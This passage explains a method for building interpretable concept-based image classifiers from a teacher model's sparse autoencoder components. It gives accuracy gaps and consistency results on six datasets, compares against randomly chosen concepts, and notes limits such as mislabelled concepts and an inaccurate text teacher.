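where c_j lists how active concept j is on each training image, and R is the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen concepts fail to reproduce. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain pattern that helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

Selection stops when the accuracy gap to the teacher is small enough or more concepts no longer help. The final linear head trains on concept lists cut off at random lengths, so it can predict from the first few concepts alone. It passed 90% confidence on a picture of a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

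Accuracy in the table is the average of the per-class accuracies, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A positive gap means the concept model was more accurate than its teacher.

| Dataset | Concepts | Gap to teacher (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
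| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the first concepts. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the accuracy the model reaches with all its concepts, and a few more gave 98%. Machines-15 and Flowers-102 needed more. The skin lesion data needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

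These gaps were measured on test images and come with no guarantee, and they compare only accuracy. Because the final head trains on the true labels, the model can be more accurate than the teacher, but it does not preserve the teacher's predictions as an invertible map would.

The small gaps are also weak evidence for the particular concepts chosen. Stammer and colleagues tested this by picking concepts at random from the same pool. On the five datasets other than skin lesions, the average gap was −0.1 points with both the random picks and the full method. The main benefit of the full method on those five datasets is a shorter list. Its lists averaged 85 concepts, compared with 192 for the random ones. On the skin lesions, the random picks fell 11.7 points short.

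The consistency column measures the similarity in meaning between the image regions that most strongly activate a concept, averaged over the chosen concepts. Over all six datasets, it averaged 0.36 with the full method and 0.27 with random picks. But a component that responds only to golf balls would also score highly, even though it only repeats a class label. The autoencoder's extra training to preserve the teacher's outputs could push its components towards the classes in this way. That training cut the gap on the skin lesions from 12.4 points to 2.2.

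A consistent concept can still have the wrong name. An automated system named one Imagenette concept after a petrol pump nozzle, but some of the regions that activate it seem to be chainsaw housings. A person can check 34 such names, but checking 8,192 would be impractical.

The method also works on text, but matching a teacher can mean little when the teacher is inaccurate, as one test on medical abstracts shows. The task was to identify each sentence's role, such as "methods" or "results". The teacher, a language model with no training for the task, was only about 28% accurate. With 23 concepts, the concept model was about 44% accurate, 16 points better than the teacher. A linear classifier that used all the autoencoder's active components was 71% accurate.
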